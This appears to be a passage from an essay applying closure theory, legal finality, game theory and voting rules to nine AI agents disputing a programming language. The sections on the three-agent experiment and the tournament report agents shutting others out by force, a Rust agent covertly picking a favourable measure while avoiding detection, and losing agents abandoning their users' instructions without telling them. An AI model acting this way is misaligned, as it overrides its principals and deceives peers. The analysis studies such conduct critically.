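Much of the research on how disputes end is about science. More than thirty scholars worked on the subject together in the United States between 1978 and 1982 (Vallverdú, 2005, *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?*). Tristram Engelhardt and Arthur Caplan, who edited the resulting book, distinguish five kinds of closure, which Beder (1991) sets out in *Controversy and Closure*. Sound argument is only one of them, although people usually expect facts and rigorous reasoning to resolve scientific disputes, as Engelhardt and Caplan note in their introduction, *Patterns of controversy and closure* (1987). The philosopher Tom Beauchamp, whose categories they partly drew on, also included a sixth kind, closure by procedure.

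| Kind of closure | What ends the dispute | How it might look among the nine agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | Everyone freely accepts one answer because they agree on the facts | A test shows that only Go runs on the users' machines |
| Consensus | One position wins general agreement, whatever the evidence | The agents drift towards Go until nobody argues for anything else |
| Procedure | The parties complete steps that they fixed in advance | Ranked pairs elects Go |
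| Negotiation | The parties accept terms that they may not think best | Rust for the core of the program, TypeScript for the web pages |
| Force | Someone with enough power imposes an end | An operator deletes all code that isn't in Go |
| Loss of interest | The parties turn to something else | The Rust agents stop objecting and work on the tests |

In *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987), Beauchamp distinguishes disputes that end in a final resolution from those that end without reaching resolution or truth. Of his six kinds of closure, only sound argument settles the question, and only if the argument is right. Consensus settles it for the parties because none of them still contests the answer, but Beauchamp notes that they may have reached agreement without relying on the evidence. Procedure and negotiation settle what the group will do, though members may still think the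 answer is wrong. Force and loss of interest stop the dispute without resolving it.

For the nine agents, whose choice is partly a matter of taste, it is enough to settle what the group will do.

### Why closed disputes reopen

A dispute that ended through force or loss of interest can look settled for years. Beder studied a plan to clean up Sydney's beaches by piping sewage further out to sea. Environmental groups opposed it in 1979, got little support and moved on. The state government made its official decision in 1983, and construction began the next year. In early 1989, newspapers revealed that local fish were badly contaminated and that the authorities had kept studies of the fish secret. That Easter, almost a quarter of a million people gathered at Bondi Beach to protest. The government called in outside experts, who judged the plan inadequate.

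A question can reopen without new evidence. Several European governments banned the sweetener saccharin in its early decades, when it threatened the sugar industry. According to Vallverdú, they allowed it again during both world wars, when sugar was scarce, and restored the bans between the wars. If the nine agents chose Go because one company was short of computing power that month, the question could return as soon as the shortage ended.

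It can be hard to tell which kind of closure has taken place. Beder points out that governments often impose a decision and present it as the result of sound argument. Martin and Richards (1995), in *Scientific Knowledge, Controversy, and Public Decision-Making*, give two accounts of the dispute over the chemist Linus Pauling's claim that very large doses of vitamin C could control cancer. Two trials at the Mayo Clinic found no benefit. On one account, the trials refuted Pauling, so sound argument closed the dispute. On the other, force closed it, because the researchers designed the trials around their own ideas of how a cancer drug should work, and the profession then denied Pauling a platform and blocked further trials.

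Vallverdú also describes *mimetic* closure, which only looks like closure by sound argument. When the United States banned another sweetener, cyclamate, in 1969, the authorities in Sweden and Finland prepared to do the same within 72 hours, without running any tests of their own. Agents that adopt a colleague's finding without checking it do much the same thing. A group's log should therefore record how the group closed each question, for example by a count, a test or an operator's order, so that later readers know how far to trust the answer.

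Sometimes a question stays closed because reversing the decision would take too much work. In the 19th century, Sydney chose between building sewers and collecting waste dry for use as fertiliser. Beder recounts in *From Pipe Dreams to Tunnel Vision* that the dry methods became most popular only after many cities had built their sewers, and nobody wanted to scrap the pipes. More than a century later, some people still want to reuse the sewage. A large amount of finished TypeScript may likewise protect the result of a vote better than any rule does. This protection is weaker if agents can easily translate the code, and it gives the winners a reason to write as much as possible before anyone can object.

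### Finality in law

Courts close disputes by procedure and then make it hard to start them again. Under the doctrine of *res judicata* (Latin for "a matter decided"), once a court has given a final judgment on a claim, the same parties can't bring that claim again, even with arguments they left out the first time. A related rule stops them from reopening an issue that the first court had to decide.

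The US Supreme Court applied the doctrine strictly in *Federated Department Stores v. Moitie* (1981). A trial court had dismissed seven lawsuits that accused a group of department stores of fixing prices. The plaintiffs in five of them appealed and won. The plaintiffs in the other two had filed new lawsuits instead of appealing, and the Supreme Court held that the original dismissals barred those new lawsuits, even though the grounds for dismissal had turned out to be wrong.

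Appeals give losers a limited chance to correct mistakes. In US federal courts, the loser of an ordinary civil case has 30 days to appeal. The appeal court examines the law afresh but accepts the trial judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong. After that, the loser needs a special reason to reopen the case, such as fraud or evidence that it couldn't have found in time, and has at most a year to raise either. These rules don't make judgments correct, and Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1953 that the Supreme Court was infallible only because it was final.

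A similar rule for agents has to define who counts as the same party. If a restarted or copied agent counts as a new party, an operator can reopen any question by starting another instance. The ban on reopening should therefore apply to the principal and every agent that works for it.

The rule also has to define what counts as the same question. "Should we use Rust?" and "Should we rewrite the slowest module in Rust?" overlap, and agents who lost the first vote could get the whole program rewritten in Rust one module at a time. But if the definition is too broad, the group can't make sensible exceptions.

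### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic tested how a dispute ends when the agents have no procedure at all. In an experiment reported in August 2026, three instances of the same model each had to move one Python program to another language. Each had instructions to use a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers had seen similar behaviour in real use. They gave the agents four hours, ran the experiment 120 times with each model and sorted the outcomes into four groups:

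- *Force*: the conflict ended because one agent shut the others out.
- *Passivity*: all but one of the agents refused to take any further part.
- *Truce*: all three agreed to a resolution, either by standing down or in some other way.
- *Not settled*: the conflict never reached any of these endings.

With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. When runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled, they usually did so within two hours.

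In many of the successful runs, the agents reached a truce without choosing a language. They explained their instructions to one another, stopped and asked a human to step in. This was probably the best result available, because only the people who had given the instructions could change them.

The 98% also leaves out some of what happened before the truce. The Mythos models often shut other agents out before resolving the conflict productively, and in some runs they ended the conflict by force for a while, then reversed this and made peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can resort to force more quickly. The three agents in each run were copies of one model, which may have made a truce easier. Agents running on different models might find it harder to predict how the others would respond to an offer.

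### A tournament among the agents

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a tournament to see which language produced the best-performing program. In the example Anthropic describes, the languages were Rust, Go and TypeScript. The Rust agent looked for a measure that the others would consider neutral but that Rust would probably win. It privately called its proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and warned itself against being caught shopping for a measure. Rust won, and the other two agents conceded gracefully, handed over the code and abandoned their users' instructions.

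The agents closed the dispute among themselves by procedure. They agreed on a test, ran it and stopped contesting the result. This is better evidence of authority than the lack of crime in Emergence AI's all-Claude town, because here the losers accepted a result that went against their own instructions. But the evidence comes from a few runs with one model, and the losers may have conceded because the test convinced them that Rust was better or because they wanted the conflict to end.

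The test was open to the same objection as a voting rule that someone picks after seeing the ballots. Speed is a reasonable measure, but so is how easily the users' staff could maintain the code, and that measure might have favoured TypeScript.

The tournament probably didn't close the dispute for two of the three users. One had asked for Go and the other for TypeScript, and their agents had no evident mandate to give that up. Either user could find the program in Rust the next day and start a new agent with the old instructions. Even the Rust user might then face the same conflict again.

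Beder found a similar pattern in Sydney, where the engineers agreed first, then the officials, while the public never fully did. A sensible employee sometimes gives way, as the losing agents did, but would tell the boss before handing over the work. Arguably, a long conflict would have served no user, but the agents could have run the same tournament and sent the users the result as a recommendation.

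### When the losers can keep their own copy

A group can hold a vote, carry out the result and still fail to close the dispute, as happened in 2016 on Ethereum, a shared ledger maintained by thousands of computers. Investors had put about $150 million worth of Ethereum's currency, ether, into a fund called The DAO, which ran as a program on the ledger. In June, someone exploited a flaw in the program and took 3.6 million ether, then worth about $50 million. A waiting period in the program kept the attacker from spending the ether for several weeks, which gave the community a short time to respond.

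Many users wanted to change the ledger so that the investors could recover their money. Others objected that the ledger was valuable because nobody could rewrite it, and that the attacker had done only what the program allowed. The community held a vote weighted by how much ether each person held. More than 85% of the votes favoured the change, though the holders of most of the ether didn't vote. On 20 July, most of the computers switched to software that moved the money to where investors could withdraw it.

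A minority kept running the old software, so their ledger did not include the change. Its coins became a separate currency, Ethereum Classic. Because both ledgers had the same history up to the split, anyone who had owned ether before the split now owned coins on both. Within days, an exchange was trading the old coins, which gave the minority a financial reason to continue.

Ethereum's consensus protocol couldn't prevent the split, because it keeps machines in agreement if they run the same rules, and this dispute was about which rules to run. The vote could also be criticized, because turnout was low and nobody had agreed beforehand that it would bind the losers. But even a much better vote might not have settled the question for people who could keep a working ledger of their own. The split did end the argument in one sense, because each side got the ledger it wanted, but they didn't reach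 one answer as a single community.

If the four Rust agents split off in the same way with a copy of the code, the group would have two understaffed projects. The companies can discourage this by sharing something that the losers can't copy, such as a budget or a contract with the program's users.

### The price of holding out

If the agents can't split up and nobody gives way, they are in a *war of attrition*. The biologist John Maynard Smith analysed such contests in the 1970s to explain why animals often settle disputes by waiting each other out. Suppose two agents want a prize worth 100, and each loses 10 for every hour it holds out. The one that holds out longer gets the prize.

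Neither can safely plan to give up at a fixed time, because an opponent that knew the plan would wait slightly longer. If the agents are in the same position and behave alike, the solution is for each to give up at random, at a rate that makes the other indifferent between staying and leaving. Let *h* be the chance per hour that the opponent gives up. Staying for a very short time *t* costs 10*t* and wins 100 with probability *ht*. These balance when

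100*h* = 10, so *h* = 0.1.

Since either agent may give up, the contest ends at a rate of 0.2 per hour and lasts 1/0.2 = 5 hours on average. Over that time each agent loses 50, for a total of 100, the full value of the prize. Each has an even chance of winning, so its average net gain is zero.

However long a contest has already lasted, the two sides can expect it to last another five hours. About one contest in seven lasts more than ten hours.

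Agents that are cheap to run do not necessarily waste less. If each agent loses only 1 for every hour it holds out, the rate at which each gives up falls to 0.01 an hour, the contest lasts 50 hours on average and the total loss is still 100. Real agents may not follow this solution, but the calculation is a reason not to assume that a dispute will be short because the agents are cheap to run.

The game also has solutions in which the dispute ends before holding out harms either agent. If both agents are sure that one of them will never give up, the other should give up at once. A vote can create this expectation, even if the loser thinks the vote was unfair, as long as both agents have the same record of who won.

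### Why fights happen when a deal would be better

Fighting, like waiting, can waste part of what is in dispute. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational states go to war when there are usually settlements that both sides would prefer. Suppose two sides dispute something worth 100, the stronger one has a 60% chance of winning a fight, and each side loses 10 by fighting, whoever wins. A fight is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to the stronger side and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to the weaker one. Both sides would do better with any split that gives the stronger side between 50 and 70. The width of this range, 20, equals their combined losses from fighting, so a more destructive fight leaves more room for a deal.

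Even so, the two sides may not reach a deal if each knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't. Suppose the stronger side thinks it would win 80% of the time, while the weaker side thinks its chance is 60%. The first will demand at least 70 and the second at least 50, but they have only 100 to divide. They can't solve this just by talking, because each would get a better deal by exaggerating its strength.

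Fearon's second explanation is that the sides may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose the stronger side would win 75% of the time if it attacked first but only 45% if the other side did. It would want at least 75 − 10 = 65 not to attack first. The weaker side could expect 55 − 10 = 45 from attacking first, so it would let the stronger side have at most 55. No split would satisfy both. They might like to promise not to attack each other, but neither could rely on the other's promise.

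The same problem arises if one side is becoming stronger, because it may demand better terms later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state comes close to building superintelligent AI.

Fearon's third explanation is that the sides can't divide the thing they are disputing. He gives it less weight because they can often compensate each other in some other way or draw lots. The nine agents need one language for one program, so they can't divide the choice. But the companies could pay each other, or trade the choice of language for a say in another part of the design.

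AI agents might be better than states at showing each other how strong they are. In an online debate about whether AIs will find it easier to coordinate than people do, one participant suggested that this would help them avoid fighting. Another replied with an example in which the sides already agree on who would win. Country A would conquer country B with probability 0.9, and a war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die that gives A nine chances in ten. But if nothing enforces the result, A can attack even after losing the roll. B's risk of conquest is then

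0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99.

Agreeing to the roll reduces B's chance of staying independent from 10% to 1%. B would do no better by surrendering in return for compensation, since A could take the compensation back. A lottery over programming languages has the same weakness if the company that owns the servers can ignore a draw it loses.

### How many votes to require

Requiring more votes for a decision can reduce the harm to losers, but it makes deadlock more likely. *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, describes this as a trade-off between the harm a member can expect from decisions others make against its wishes and the time and effort needed to reach a decision. The expected harm falls as the required number of votes rises, and reaches zero when every member has a veto. The time and effort increase, steeply near unanimity, because each of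 the last few members can demand special terms. The best requirement minimizes the sum of the two.

These invented figures show why a group might require more agents to consent on some questions than on others. Suppose the expected harm to an agent is 0.5 times the number of agents whose consent the group doesn't need when it names a branch, 6 times that number when it chooses a language, and 20 times that number when it decides whether to publish the companies' private data.

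| Votes needed | Cost of deciding | Total cost: branch name | Total cost: language | Total cost: private data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 48 | 160 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 38 | 122 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 29 | 85 |
| 7 | 12 | 13 | 24 | 52 |
| 9 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Any single agent should be able to name a branch, while choosing the language should need about seven votes and publishing private data should need all nine. A simple majority isn't the best option for any of these three decisions. Buchanan and Tullock likewise saw nothing special about majority rule.

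Their critics replied that failing to act can also harm members. The political scientist Douglas Rae made this point in 1969 by counting how often a member gets a result it didn't want, including when the group rejects a change the member supports. If each of the nine agents is equally likely to support or oppose any proposal, independently of the others, each gets a result it didn't want 36% of the time under majority rule and almost 50% of the time under unanimity. Rae's argument is strong for the choice of language, because there is no program without one, but weaker for the private data, because the companies can carry on as before if nobody publishes it.

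High requirements might be practical for AI agents because they can exchange proposals quickly. This is uncertain, though, because some runs of the number game stalled even though the agents had nothing to gain from disagreeing.

### Deadlines, defaults and reopening

A deadline limits how much the agents can lose by holding out. Suppose the two agents in the war of attrition know that a coin toss will settle the dispute after one hour. Neither will give up before then, because an even chance of winning 100 is worth more than the 10 each loses by waiting. Together they lose 20 instead of 100, and they would lose nothing if the toss came immediately.

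What happens if the agents miss the deadline matters as much as the deadline itself. If the group will use Rust unless the agents agree on something else within the hour, the agent that wants Rust can win by waiting, so whoever sets the default has effectively won the dispute. Cancelling the project if there is no agreement also favours one side, the company that needs the program least, because it can most credibly threaten to walk away.

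A good default for the nine agents is to count the ballots. They could submit sealed rankings at the start and then negotiate until the deadline. If they all agree on a compromise, they adopt it. Otherwise, they open the ballots and apply ranked pairs. No agent can gain by stalling unless it expects to do well in the count, and such an agent has a fair claim to the result. However, an agent could lie about its ballot during the talks, so the others shouldn't make concessions based on what it claims.

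After the decision, the group needs rules for reopening it. A complete ban would be unwise, because the agents may discover that TypeScript lacks a library they need. They could borrow the courts' approach and allow a new vote if someone shows that the count was wrong, that a voter cheated or that an important fact has come to light since the vote. Neither a change of mind nor the arrival of new agents would be enough. Someone has to judge whether a fact is new and important, and the winners shouldn't do it alone.

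The group can also require more votes to replace a decision than to make it. This can stop a majority cycle like the one on the second profile. If replacing the current language takes six votes, the group can move from TypeScript to Go (7–2) and from Go to Rust (6–3), but it can't leave Rust, because only five agents prefer TypeScript to Rust.

With nine agents and three options, requiring seven votes rules out cycles. An agent with a consistent ranking can support at most two of the three steps in a cycle, so nine agents can give the steps at most 18 votes, but a cycle would need 21, seven for each step.

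The same requirement also makes bad results hard to reverse. If the runoff has elected TypeScript on the first profile, the six agents who prefer Go can't get the seventh vote they need. A group that plans to make its decisions hard to reverse should therefore use a rule like ranked pairs, which would have chosen Go.

A new vote wastes less work if it happens between versions of the program than halfway through one, so the group could allow requests for a new vote only between versions, except in emergencies. It could also limit each company to one request per version, however many agents it runs.

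These rules work only if the agents know about them. A newly started instance has no memory of the dispute and may raise the question again in good faith. The log should therefore record the reasons for closing the question and the conditions for reopening it, and every new agent should read it before starting work.
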